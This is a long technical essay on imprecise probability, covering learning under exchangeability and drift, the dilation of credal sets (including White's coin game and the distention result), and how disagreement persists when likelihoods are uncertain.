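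Peter Walley distinguished evidence of symmetry from symmetry of evidence, and ignorance supplies only the latter. An agent that knows nothing about a series has no reason to treat toss 3 differently from toss 300, so its credal set should be permutable, as the vacuous prior is. But the agent also has no reason to exclude members of the set for which order matters, and those members may yield quite different predictions from the same data. De Cooman and colleagues note that people judge observations exchangeable when they have evidence that similar physical processes produce them.

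Even a justified judgment of exchangeability doesn't guarantee learning. *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities* (de Cooman, De Bock and Diniz, 2015) extends de Finetti's theorem to imprecise beliefs, replacing the single distribution μ over the chance with a set of distributions. Only the counts of each outcome then affect what the agent believes next. The judgment also restricts beliefs before any data arrive. For example, if the upper probability of heads is 0.2, the upper probability of getting one head and one tail in two tosses is 0.32. But the least committal exchangeable set, which allows every distribution over the chance, is as inert as the vacuous prior.

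### Five comparable cases or a million

When s = 2, the interval for the next observation has a width of 2/(n+2), where n is the number of observations exchangeable with it. The width is 2/7, or about 0.29, with five such observations and about 0.000002 with a million.

Suppose a hospital has a million patient records and wants to know whether an operation will help someone with a rare disease. Only five of the records are of people with this disease who had the operation. If the doctors consider those five comparable and the rest irrelevant, the width of their credence interval is 0.29, regardless of how many other records the hospital has.

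Observations can also be comparable within groups. In an example de Cooman and colleagues use, Nathalie keeps three coins in a bag and hands one to Arthur before each toss. If she picks at random each time, all the tosses are exchangeable. If she rotates through the coins, order matters in the whole series but not among the tosses of any one coin. De Finetti called this partial exchangeability. In an endless series, each type of observation then has its own unknown chance, and long-run data reveal the chance of every type that keeps turning up.

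How much an agent can learn about one type from another depends on how the agent's priors connect their chances. If the doctors are sure that the success rate for the rare disease is within 0.05 of the rate for a common one, a million cases of the common disease give them an interval about 0.1 wide for the rare one, which is narrower than the interval they get from the five exact matches. More cases of the common disease won't narrow it below 0.1, because they don't show whether the rare disease's rate is higher or lower.

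Stationarity is a weaker judgment than exchangeability. A process is stationary if every pattern has the same probability whenever it starts. Daily rain, seasons aside, may be roughly stationary even though the order of days matters because wet days cluster. By the ergodic decomposition, every stationary probability function is a weighted average of ergodic ones. Under an ergodic function, the frequency of any finite pattern in one endless run almost surely equals the pattern's probability. Long-run data therefore show how often rain follows two dry days, or any other finite sequence of weather.

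Imprecise credences may become precise very slowly, because the more of the past a forecast takes into account, the fewer comparable cases there are. If tomorrow's weather depends on the pattern of wet and dry days over the past 20 days, there are 2²⁰ possible patterns, or about a million. A million days of records, which would take more than 2,700 years to collect, would contain on average about one example of each.

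### One urn or many

The clearest positive result concerns repeated draws, with replacement, from one urn of unknown composition. Massimo Marinacci proved in 2002 that disagreement among an agent's priors fades as draws accumulate. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, restate the result and extend it to cases where all of the agent's models are wrong.

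One of their urns holds three balls, each red or white, and the agent gives each of the four possible compositions a probability of at least 1/10. At first the probability of drawing white ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. After 20 white balls in 30 draws, it ranges from 0.664 to 0.667. The minimum of 1/10 has the same effect here as a cap on s.

The extension shows that a credal set can become precise without the agent understanding the process. Suppose the agent believes it is drawing from a fixed urn that is either one third or two thirds white. Its credal set contains two priors, which give "two thirds white" probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4. In fact, someone secretly swaps the urn before each draw so that the colours repeat the pattern white, white, red. Under both priors, the probability that the next ball is white converges to 2/3, though anyone who spotted the pattern could predict the colour of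 every ball.

If the draws alternate between white and red, the same two priors never agree. After every second draw, the evidence favours neither of the two compositions, so the priors return to their starting forecasts for white, 0.50 and 0.58. Marinacci and Massari argue that such ties are exceptional when an agent chooses among finitely many models of independent draws, but they hesitate to conclude that disagreement usually fades in practice. For example, economists have proposed several models of stock returns and, despite plentiful data, have been unable to choose between them by testing.

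Epstein and Seo consider a different case, where each draw comes from a different urn. Every urn holds 100 balls, red or blue. The agent has the same information about each urn but no reason to think they are identical. Suppose it believes that one administrator put the same mix of 80 balls in every urn, while the other 20 vary from urn to urn in a way it doesn't understand. If half of those 80 are red, the chance of drawing red from any urn is between 0.4 and 0.6.

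The agent's choices can show whether it worries about differences between urns. In one bet, a fair coin determines whether the agent is paid 1 for drawing red or for drawing blue from the first urn. This bet is worth 0.5 whatever the urn holds. In a second bet, the coin determines whether the agent is paid for red from the first urn or for blue from the second. Its worst-case value is 0.4, because the first urn may hold more blue and the second more red. Epstein and Seo's agent evaluates bets by their worst case, so it prefers the first bet. Someone sure that the urns were identical would value both at 0.5.

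Draws from other urns can teach this agent about the 80 common balls, but it doesn't expect them to reveal anything about the 20 variable balls in the next urn. Its interval for the next draw therefore keeps a width of 0.2 after a million draws. (A given selection of common balls also makes the data probable to several different degrees, depending on the variable ones, so Epstein and Seo average these likelihoods before updating.)

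The credal set is permutable but not strictly exchangeable, because its members can treat the urns differently. This seems the right way to model someone who knows of no differences between their cases, though there may be some. But the estimated share of variable balls is subjective. An agent who thinks there are none expects to learn everything, while one who thinks all 100 vary doesn't try to learn at all.

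An agent might want its preferences to treat the urns alike, to ignore outcomes that can no longer happen, and never to make it reverse a plan as information comes in. Epstein and Seo show that if the preferences meet all three requirements, the model reduces to de Finetti's. They relax the third so that it covers only an agent who first collects a sample and then bets once on the remaining urns.

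### When the chance drifts

Older cases can also stop being comparable to new ones. Suppose someone replaces a coin after every 100 tosses, and the agent is as ignorant about each new coin as it was about the first. With s at 2, the width falls from 1 to 0.02 over each coin's 100 tosses, then returns to 1 with the next coin. After a million tosses, the agent is no better informed about the next coin than it was about the first at the start.

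Gradual change has a similar effect. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of heads moves by at most 0.0001 per toss, in either direction. A rough rule is to use the last m tosses and widen the interval to allow for drift. The average chance over those tosses differs from the next toss's chance by at most 0.0001 × (m+1)/2. Extending the interval by that much at each end adds 0.0001 × (m+1) to its width.

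| Recent tosses used | Width with no drift | Allowance for drift | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.001 | 0.286 |
| 50 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.044 |
| 140 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| 5,000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Under this rule the best window is about 140 tosses, and the interval is never narrower than 0.028, however long the series. If the chance drifts a hundred times more slowly, the best window is ten times as long and the interval is a tenth as wide.

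Drift keeps the credal set wide only because the agent doesn't know how the chance changes. Suppose instead the agent knows that before each toss there is a 1% probability that someone replaces the coin with one drawn at random from a bag whose contents the agent also knows. The probability functions in its credal set may initially differ widely about the first coin's bias, but that coin is eventually replaced, and their forecasts converge. The agent's credence about the next toss therefore becomes precise even though the bias keeps changing.

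### Frequencies that never settle

So far, imprecision has been a feature of the agent's credences. Some statisticians instead treat lower and upper probabilities as features of physical processes, as frequentists do with ordinary probabilities. *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability* (Walley and Fine 1982) proposes models of repeated, unlinked experiments in which unstable frequencies are the favoured outcome. The size of the fluctuations then gives some basis for estimating the interval between the lower and upper probabilities.

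Such instability could arise if the tosses came in blocks, each ten times as long as all the earlier blocks together, and the chance of heads alternated between 0.4 and 0.6 from one block to the next. The overall frequency of heads would then swing between about 0.42 and 0.58 forever. If an agent treats all the tosses as exchangeable and sets s to 2, its interval has a width of 2/(n+2) whatever the outcomes, so the interval becomes extremely narrow even though the frequency it surrounds keeps moving. A narrow interval therefore doesn't show that the observations were comparable.

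*Learning Convex Sets of Probability from Data* builds on Walley and Fine's work. It describes a series as drawn from a convex set of distributions, finds that the set leaves observable traces in the outcomes, and gives counterparts of the laws of large numbers for such series. Fierens, Rêgo and Fine look for a different kind of trace: the overall frequency may settle while some subsequences have other frequencies. The alternating urn is an extreme case, since half the balls are white overall but every odd-numbered ball is white. In earlier work, Fierens and Fine took first steps towards inferring a set of probability functions from frequencies, and applied their method to data on vowels.

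On these accounts, an agent could discover imprecision, so more data might justify a wide interval. The accounts still leave a good deal to judgment, because any finite stretch of the swinging series also fits a frequency that will settle later. And an analyst who is free to pick any subsequence after seeing the data can always find one that is all heads, so someone has to decide in advance which subsequences count.

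### How an agent judges comparability

The judgment usually starts from what the agent knows about how the observations arose. Epstein and Seo discuss a policy maker who wants to learn from the growth rates of other countries. The policy maker can adjust for every difference between countries that they can think of. But as the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf pointed out, theories of growth are open-ended, so nobody can be confident of having thought of them all.

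Conditioning can't correct a judgment of exchangeability if every prior in the credal set accepts it. Exchangeable priors respond only to counts, so the agent could watch a coin alternate between heads and tails for a thousand tosses and still put the probability of heads on the next toss near one half. To notice the pattern, the agent must have given some probability to such patterns beforehand.

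That probability can be tiny. Suppose the agent gives a probability of one in a million to strict alternation, and otherwise uses the flat prior over biases. Twenty alternating tosses are about 1.9 million times as probable under strict alternation, so the odds become about two to one in its favour. After thirty alternating tosses, they are about 2,400 to one. But if the credal set contains every positive probability for alternation, belief inertia returns. So the agent has to choose a minimum probability for the hypothesis that its cases aren't comparable, and it can only do this for the kinds of non-comparability it has thought of.

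Some differences between cases also don't show up in the data the agent collects. Suppose a large collection of urns is in random order, and half of them hold 40 red balls in 100 while the other half hold 60. One draw from each urn gives red half the time, as if every urn held 50, so even a billion such draws wouldn't reveal the difference. But if the agent drew twice from each urn, with replacement, the two colours would match 52% of the time instead of 50%, which should become noticeable after a few thousand urns.

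## Dilation: evidence that widens a credal set

Surprising data, such as ten heads in ten tosses, can widen a credence interval that an ordinary result would have narrowed. Dilation is stranger because the interval widens whichever result the agent learns.

A partition is a list of possible results of which exactly one will occur, such as heads and tails. It dilates an event A if, for every result E on the list,

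lower(A | E) < lower(A) ≤ upper(A) < upper(A | E),

where "lower" and "upper" stand for the lower and upper probabilities.

### Matching a coin to an unknown

*Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2022) sets out the standard example. An agent's credal set has two members, which give some event G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The agent will also toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with G. Let A be the event that either the coin lands heads and G occurs, or it lands tails and G does not occur.

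A member that gives G the probability g gives A the probability ½g + ½(1−g), which is ½ whatever g is. So the agent's credence in A is exactly ½. If the agent learns that the coin landed heads, A is true exactly when G is, so the credence in A widens to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. It widens to the same range if the agent learns that the coin landed tails, because A is then true exactly when G is false.

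This can't happen to a sharp credence, which has no width before or after. Each member of the set also updates in the ordinary way. The member that gives G a probability of 0.1 moves to 0.1 on heads and 0.9 on tails, which average 0.5, and the other member does the reverse. The final interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 either way, but the toss determines which member is at which end.

Constantinos Goutis explained the mechanism in a comment published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. The imprecision was present from the start in the joint events. "A and heads" has a probability of 0.05 under one member of the set and 0.45 under the other, while "A and tails" has 0.45 and 0.05. These differences cancel in the sum, so both members give A a probability of 0.5. Learning how the coin landed rules out one of the joint events, and the difference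 in the other no longer cancels. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agree that conditioning reveals this indeterminacy rather than creates it.

### When evidence dilates an event

Dilation requires the agent to be unsure how the event and the evidence are related. In an example from Peter Walley, a coin is fair on each of two tosses, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. The probability of two heads could be anything from 0, if the second toss always differs from the first, to 0.5, if it always matches. Learning only that the second toss landed heads widens the agent's credence in heads on the first toss from 0.5 to the interval from 0 to 1. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, consider this reasonable, since heads on the second toss could be evidence for either heads or tails on the first.

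Seidenfeld and Wasserman worked out the main conditions for dilation in 1993. Suppose a partition dilates A, and let E be any result in it. Under every member of the credal set that gives A its lowest probability after E, A and E must be negatively correlated, so that p(A and E) is less than p(A) × p(E). Under every member that gives A its highest probability after E, they must be positively correlated. If the set is closed and convex, it must also contain a member under which A and E are independent. In the matching example, p(A) × p(heads) is 0.25, which lies between the two members' values for p(A and heads), 0.05 and 0.45, and A and heads are independent under an equal mixture of the members. If A and E are independent under every member, dilation is impossible.

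Those conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Seidenfeld and Wasserman also found a sufficient condition, which isn't necessary. Dilation occurs if, for each E, A and E are negatively correlated under some member that gives A its lowest initial probability and positively correlated under some member that gives A its highest.

Pedersen and Wheeler tried to close the gap between these results by looking at members whose conditional probabilities are close to the extremes as well as those exactly at them. They announced a condition that was both necessary and sufficient, but Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, proved that it is only necessary. In their counterexample, the credal set consists of two functions and their mixtures, and the partition has two results:

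| | A at first | A after E₁ | A after E₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.625 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Second function | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

The correlations are as Pedersen and Wheeler require, but E₁ raises the lower probability of A from 0.25 to 0.27, so there is no dilation. For dilation with two functions and two results, one of the results must move each function's probability for A past the other's starting value, which reverses their order. Here the first function would have had to fall below 0.25. Wasserman and Seidenfeld, who have a correct condition for any partition with two results, describe the requirement similarly for a simple case like this, saying that the agent's uncertainty about how A depends on the evidence must be large relative to its uncertainty about A.

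### White's coin game

The blog post *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008) summarizes a talk in which the philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue that credences should be sharp. In his example, you have no idea whether a proposition p is true, so your credence in it runs from 0 to 1. White, who knows whether p is true, writes "p" on one side of a fair coin and "not p" on the other, with the true one on the heads side. A coat of paint hides which side is heads. You toss the coin, and it lands with "p" showing.

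You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, so you must have the same credence in both. But the chance of seeing "p" was ½ whether p was true or false, so seeing it gives you no evidence about p. Your credence in p therefore still ranges from 0 to 1, and your credence in heads widens from ½ to the same range. The same would have happened if you had seen "not p". White finds it absurd that looking at a coin you know to be fair should have this effect, and concludes that your credence in p should have been ½ all along.

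James Joyce replies that the visible side is highly relevant to whether the coin landed heads. Someone 90% sure of p would become 90% sure of heads after seeing "p", and someone 10% sure of p would become 10% sure of heads. The visible side is irrelevant only for someone whose credence in p is exactly ½. In a passage that Pedersen and Wheeler quote, Joyce writes that for an agent with imprecise credences "there is no justification for treating the events as independent".

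Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum make a related point. In White's game you learn a biconditional, a statement of the form "X if and only if Y", and learning one produces surprising results even for someone whose credences are sharp throughout. The person who was 90% sure of p ends up 90% sure that a fair coin landed heads, despite having learned nothing about p. These replies seem to me to defeat the argument from intuition, because a known chance of ½ settles your credence in heads only while you have no evidence about how this toss landed.

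Topey raises a different objection in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires, roughly, that your present credence agree with the credence you expect to have later. Topey argues that combining this principle with Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs in White's game. You know before you toss the coin that your interval for heads will run from 0 to 1, so the principle seems to require that it be that wide already.

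The best answer is that every member of the set satisfies Reflection. If a member assigns p a probability of 0.9, its probability for heads will become either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances, and the average is its present 0.5. Only the interval violates Reflection, so a defender of imprecise credences has to apply the principle to probability functions and reject it for intervals.

Pedersen and Wheeler look for a position between White's and Joyce's. In their version of the example, someone tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias out of the agent's sight, then announces whether the outcomes match. They accept that the announcement and the fair toss are dependent, but hold that the agent may keep its credence of 0.5 in heads on the fair coin. They rely on the fact that irrelevance need not be symmetric when credences are imprecise, so the announcement could be irrelevant to the fair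 toss even though the toss is relevant to the announcement.

This works only if the agent uses differently constructed sets for the two questions. Any single function that gives ½ to heads on the fair coin, ½ to a match, and ½ to heads given a match must also give ½ to heads on the other coin. So an agent with one credal set for everything still faces White's choice between dilation and a sharp credence. Pedersen and Wheeler add that an agent who guesses the fair coin's result by tossing another fair coin will break even on average at even odds. The same is true for an event of any probability, so it doesn't show that 0.5 is the right credence.

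### Paying to avoid free information

Dilation can also cost the agent money. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent with sharp credences who maximizes expected utility. After learning something, the agent can still do what it would have done anyway, and it switches only if another option now has a higher expected value.

Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays 1 dollar if A is true in the matching example. Before the toss, the ticket's expected value is 50 cents under both members of the credal set, so buying it has an expected gain of 10 cents. After the toss, however the coin landed, the ticket's expected value is 10 cents under one member and 90 cents under the other. An agent that chooses by worst-case expected value (Γ-maximin) will then refuse the ticket. Foreseeing this, the agent would pay up to 10 cents for someone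 to hide the coin until it has bought the ticket. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld call such a payment "negative tuition".

Yet an agent with either credence alone would pay to see the coin. An agent that gives G a probability of 0.1 would buy only after tails, when it values the ticket at 90 cents. This gains 50 cents half the time, or 25 cents on average, instead of 10. An agent with the other credence would gain just as much by buying only after heads. The imprecise agent can't follow both plans, and its caution leads it to follow neither.

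The loss depends on the decision rule. If the agent may choose any option that is best under some member of its credal set, it can still buy the ticket after the toss, but it isn't guaranteed to. It could also avoid the loss by committing to the purchase in advance. Stewart and Nielsen point out that agents with sharp credences can also be willing to pay to avoid information if their probabilities are not countably additive.

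Dilation occurs in practice. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention a 1990 study in which Kurt Weichselberger and Sigrid Pöhlmann found it in an expert system, a program that reasons from stored expert knowledge, and suggested not gathering the information that caused it. Pedersen and Wheeler oppose any such general policy, because dilation can be a sign that two events may be connected. In the matching example, the wide interval shows the agent that it should find out about G before staking much on A.

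### Can the agent rule out dilation?

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore two ways to avoid or reduce dilation. The agent could change its updating rule, or it could restrict which credal sets it counts as reasonable.

Switching to a rule that discards members that predicted the evidence badly doesn't prevent dilation. Both members in the matching example gave heads a probability of ½, so neither predicted better. Henry Kyburg's theory avoids dilation by keeping the more precise estimate of ½, but this requires giving up conditioning.

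Restricting the sets could prevent dilation, but the restriction would have to be strict. Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider sets of distributions around the uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. Under mild conditions, such a set can be immune to dilation only if it consists of all the distributions whose highest density is at most some fixed multiple of their lowest. They conclude that immunity depends on the set's shape, not its size.

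But the immunity disappears once the agent can also toss coins. Suppose an event E has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and the agent has a fair coin and another coin that lands heads with probability 0.45. Let F be true if either the fair coin lands heads and E is true, or the fair coin lands tails, E is false and the other coin lands heads. The probability of F is initially between 0.28 and 0.335. Learning how the fair coin landed widens this range to between 0.2 and 0.4 if it landed heads, and to between 0.27 and 0.36 if it landed tails.

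Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that a suitable second coin exists whenever an event has an imprecise probability strictly between 0 and 1. A ban on dilation, modelled on Moss's ban on inert sets, would therefore rule out nearly all imprecision. The agent could still ban dilation for just a few events it cares about, but F would probably not be one of them.

### Dilation and the long run

Seidenfeld has described dilation as the opposite of the familiar shrinking of disagreement as people share more evidence. To test this in the matching example, suppose the agent also receives signals about G, each right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A signal that favours G multiplies every member's odds on G by 4, and a signal against G divides them by 4. The table shows the credence in A after the coin lands heads, by how many more signals favour G than oppose it.

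| Signals for G minus signals against | A before the toss | A after heads | Width after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 to 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.88 to 0.998 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.998 to 0.99997 | 0.002 |

With a lead of two or more signals, the toss no longer dilates A in the strict sense, because the interval after heads lies entirely above 0.5, which makes the coin useful evidence about A. If the signals keep coming, the lead grows without limit in one direction or the other, and the members of the credal set come to agree about both G and A.

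Without signals about G, the interval after heads stays at 0.1 to 0.9, even if the agent tosses a million other coins. The members' forecasts of those coins still count as merging, because they never differed. So dilation can be temporary or permanent, depending on whether the agent gets evidence about the event behind it, here G. Stewart and Nielsen likewise note that short-run dilation is consistent with long-run merging.

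### Distention

Stewart and Nielsen also object that dilation concerns one event, while the merging theorems use the total variation distance, which covers all events. The right short-run contrast with merging is therefore growth in the set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between any two members. They call it distention when the diameter grows no matter which result the agent learns.

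In the matching example, the diameter is 0.8 before the toss, because the members already disagree that much about G, and it is still 0.8 afterwards. So dilation doesn't imply distention. To show that distention doesn't imply dilation either, Stewart and Nielsen use two functions over four possibilities:

| Possibility | Probability under P | Probability under Q |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.1 |
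| Second | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The distance between P and Q is 1/10. The agent then learns whether the truth is among the first two possibilities or the last two. If it is among the first two, P gives the first possibility 1/3 and Q gives it 1/2, so the distance rises to 1/6. If it is among the last two, P gives the third possibility 1/7 and Q gives it 1/4, so the distance rises to 3/28, or about 0.107. But no partition of these four possibilities dilates any event. In another of their examples, a single partition causes both dilation and distention, and the diameter grows from 0.29 to either 0.30 or 0.46.

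Even a credal set that is certain to merge can therefore move further from agreement at the next step, whatever the agent learns. How much this matters depends partly on how we measure disagreement. In the example with P and Q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P falls from 0.069 to either 0.057 or 0.035, depending on the result, so by that measure the functions move closer together in both cases.

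### When more data make dilation worse

Timothy Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied how much credal sets dilate and how this changes as data accumulate. In several common models, they related the extent of dilation to how far the set's members are from treating the event and the evidence as independent. They also examined a case that Luis Pericchi and Walley had found in 1991, in which dilation grows with the sample size.

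Suppose an agent wants to know the mean θ of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its credal set contains every prior of the form 0.9P + 0.1Q, where P is a standard normal distribution and Q can be any distribution. After n observations, it computes the usual 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample average. Before the data arrive, every prior gives a probability of 0.95 that this interval will contain θ. The table shows how that probability changes if the sample average is 0, alongside the probability that θ is within 0.1 of 0.

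| Observations | θ is in the 95% interval | θ is within 0.1 of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.41 to 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 to 0.996 | above 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 to 0.9996 | above 0.999 |

The agent becomes nearly certain about the fixed range, while its credence about the confidence interval dilates until it spans almost everything from 0 to 1. The dilation occurs because Q may put all its probability on a value just outside the confidence interval. However large the sample, the data are about 15% as probable at that value as at the sample average. P spreads its probability over a wide range, most of which a large sample rules out, so the probability P gives the data falls much faster than the probability Q gives them. Conditioning therefore shifts weight from P to Q.

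Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman found that wider intervals avoid the problem if their length shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n) instead of 1/√n. For example, at 10,000 observations, an interval that extends √(2 ln n / n) on either side of the average is about twice as wide as the usual one, and every prior in the set gives it a probability above 0.99.

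## Uncertain likelihoods: agreeing on the data but not on its meaning

In the matching example, the agent could learn about G from signals that were each right 80% of the time. That figure was the same for every member of its credal set, so each signal changed all their odds by the same factor. Evidence rarely comes with a known accuracy. Epstein and Halevy (2020), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, give the example of policy makers in the COVID-19 pandemic, who needed the fatality rate among everyone infected but observed only the rate among people who had tested positive. More confirmed cases would make the estimate of the observed rate more precise, but wouldn't show how that rate relates to the rate among everyone infected.

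These policy makers lacked a likelihood, the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis. If the likelihoods are uncertain, the members of a credal set may not converge even with more data.

### Signals of unknown accuracy

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study two people who watch the same endless series of signals, each either a or b. The signals depend on a hidden state, A or B, but neither person knows how often each state produces an a. Each person has a prior probability π for state A and two density curves, f_A and f_B, which represent their beliefs about the long-run share of a-signals if the state is A or B, respectively.

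Suppose r of the first n signals are a. If the long-run share is x, the probability of that particular series is xʳ(1−x)ⁿ⁻ʳ. The probability of the series given state A is the average of this over f_A:

∫ xʳ(1−x)ⁿ⁻ʳ f_A(x) dx.

As n grows, xʳ(1−x)ⁿ⁻ʳ becomes a narrow spike around the observed share, which approaches some limit ρ. The integral is then close to f_A(ρ) times the area of the spike. For state B it is close to f_B(ρ) times the same area, so the area cancels in Bayes' rule and the credence in A approaches

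πf_A(ρ) / (πf_A(ρ) + (1−π)f_B(ρ)).

If π is 0.5 and f_A(ρ) is nine times f_B(ρ), the credence converges to 0.9. If the two densities are equal, it converges to 0.5. More data can't remove the remaining uncertainty in either case, because even an endless series reveals nothing about the state beyond ρ.

For example, let f_A(x) be 2x and f_B(x) be 2(1−x), so that a-signals are probably common in state A and rare in state B. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 in A has a credence of (r+1)/(n+2) after seeing r a-signals in n. That is 0.83 after 9 in 10 and 0.899 after 900 in 1,000, and it never passes 0.9 if a-signals keep arriving at the same rate. Someone who knew that every signal was 90% accurate would have reached odds of 43 million to one in favour of A after 9 a-signals in 10.

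The same formula applies to each member of a credal set. Suppose the members share the two curves but their values of π range from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows the credence in A that each member approaches as data accumulate.

| f_A(ρ) to f_B(ρ) | Lowest credence in A | Highest credence in A | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.08 |
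| 999 to 1 | 0.991 | 0.9999 | 0.009 |

So endless data act like a single piece of evidence of limited strength. If the members also have different curves, they may disagree about which state that evidence favours.

### Why this is compatible with Blackwell–Dubins

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the density curves are positive everywhere, so neither person rules out any long-run share. The two people therefore give probability zero to the same events in the series of signals, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. Their forecasts of the next signal both approach ρ, and the total variation distance between their probabilities for all future signals goes to zero. But the state is not an event in the series, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will come to agree about it. The theorem about convergence to the truth doesn't guarantee this either, because it covers only hypotheses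 that the whole series would settle.

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that decisions usually depend on the state. An economist evaluating a policy wants to know what the policy will do, not what the next study of similar policies will estimate.

The usual model avoids the problem by assuming that everyone knows how often each state produces each signal. Under this assumption, if someone is certain that the signals are 80% accurate but only 60% of them are a, that person still becomes certain of A and keeps forecasting that 80% of future signals will be a. They attribute the shortfall to chance, however long it lasts.

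### Agreement that comes and goes

It is natural to think that small doubts about the signals would cause only small disagreements. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that they can cause large ones. Here is a version of their main example for a credal set with two members, P and Q. P starts with a credence of 1/3 in state A, and Q starts with 2/3. P is 99% sure that the signals' accuracy lies between 0.755 and 0.765, and Q is 99% sure that it lies between 0.735 and 0.745. Both spread the other 1% evenly over all accuracies from 0 to 1. Now suppose that 76% of the signals are a:

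| Signals seen | P's credence in A | Q's credence in A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| 5,000 | above 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 20,000 | above 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The first hundred signals show that a is common, which is strong evidence for A under both members' likelihoods. Telling a share of 0.76 from one of 0.74 takes thousands more. Once the data do so, Q's result depends on the 1% of its probability that was spread evenly, under which a share of 0.76 is equally probable in both states. Q's probability for A therefore returns to its prior value.

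If the share had been 0.74, Q's probability for A would have gone to 1 and P's would have returned to 1/3. Each member thus assigns 99% probability to the outcome in which it converges on the true state and the other doesn't. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the period of agreement can last as long as you like if the initial doubts are small enough, and that smaller doubts need not reduce the disagreement that follows.

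This matters for decisions. Suppose a ticket costs 80 cents and pays 1 dollar if the state is A. After 1,000 signals, buying it has positive expected value under both members of the set, so the set is effectively sharp for this choice. After 20,000 signals, buying has positive expected value under only one of them.

The general theorem is that small doubts of this kind exist near every model with known frequencies, even one in which both people expect the same frequencies. It doesn't follow that most small doubts have this effect. Q also reacts strangely, treating a share of 0.74 as near-proof of A and a share of 0.76 as meaningless. Acemoglu and colleagues defend such reversals with a case about weapons inspectors. Radioactive residue at three sites in a country suggests a covert nuclear programme, but residue at every site suggests a faulty instrument. That seems right about extreme results,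 but it hardly justifies a reversal between 0.74 and 0.76. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove a weaker result for people who always take more a-signals to favour A. Lasting disagreement is still possible between two such people, but they no longer consider it nearly certain.

Whether small doubts matter depends largely on how fast the tails of the density curves fall away from the most likely value. Suppose one person expects an accuracy of about 0.8 and another about 0.6, both start with credence 0.5 in A, and 80% of the signals are a. The person who expected 0.8 becomes nearly certain of A. For the other person, the share of a signals is 0.2 higher than expected in state A and 0.4 higher than expected in state B.

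- If that person's curves are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smaller surprise is about 400 times as probable as the larger one. Their credence in A ends above 0.99, and narrower curves would bring it even closer to 1.
- If the density instead falls with the square of the distance, the smaller surprise is only four times as probable, and the credence ends at 0.8. Narrowing the curves doesn't help, because it leaves the ratio at four.

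Such fat tails arise naturally when someone doubts their own model. For example, a normal curve whose spread is unknown becomes a t-distribution, which has fat tails. But the disagreement shrinks as the expectations get closer. With expected accuracies of 0.75 and 0.70 and a share of 75%, the second person ends at 0.988.

### Several likelihoods at once

So far each state has had one fixed share of a-signals, even if nobody knew it. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, consider an agent who thinks that the link between the hidden quantity and the data may change from one observation to the next. Their model has three main parts:

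- The parameter set contains the possible values of whatever stays the same throughout, which the agent tries to learn. The agent has one or more priors over these values.
- The likelihood set contains several likelihoods, any of which may apply to any observation. It represents influences that the agent understands too poorly to try to learn.
- The threshold α, between 0 and 1, discards explanations of the past that predicted the data badly, as the earlier threshold of one tenth discarded priors. An explanation combines a prior with a choice of likelihood for each past observation.

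To forecast the next observation, the agent combines what it now believes about the parameter with every likelihood in the set.

In their example, the agent draws one ball from each of a series of urns, each holding five balls. One of these, the common ball, is the same colour in every urn, and a fair coin decided at the start whether that colour was black or white. Each urn has its own administrator, who chooses the other four balls and must include at least one of each colour. The parameter is the colour of the common ball, and the likelihood set covers the cases of one, two or three black balls among the other four.

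At first the probability of drawing black ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose that 60% of a long series of draws are black. The best explanation is that the common ball is black, with three other black balls whenever the agent drew black and only one whenever it drew white. This gives each black draw a probability of 0.8 and each white draw a probability of 0.6. If the common ball is white, the best explanation gives each black draw a probability of 0.6 and each white draw 0.8. Every black draw therefore favours a black common ball by a factor of 4/3, and every white draw favours a white one by the same factor. After 60 black draws in 100, the best explanation with a black common ball makes the draws about 300 times as probable as the best one with a white common ball.

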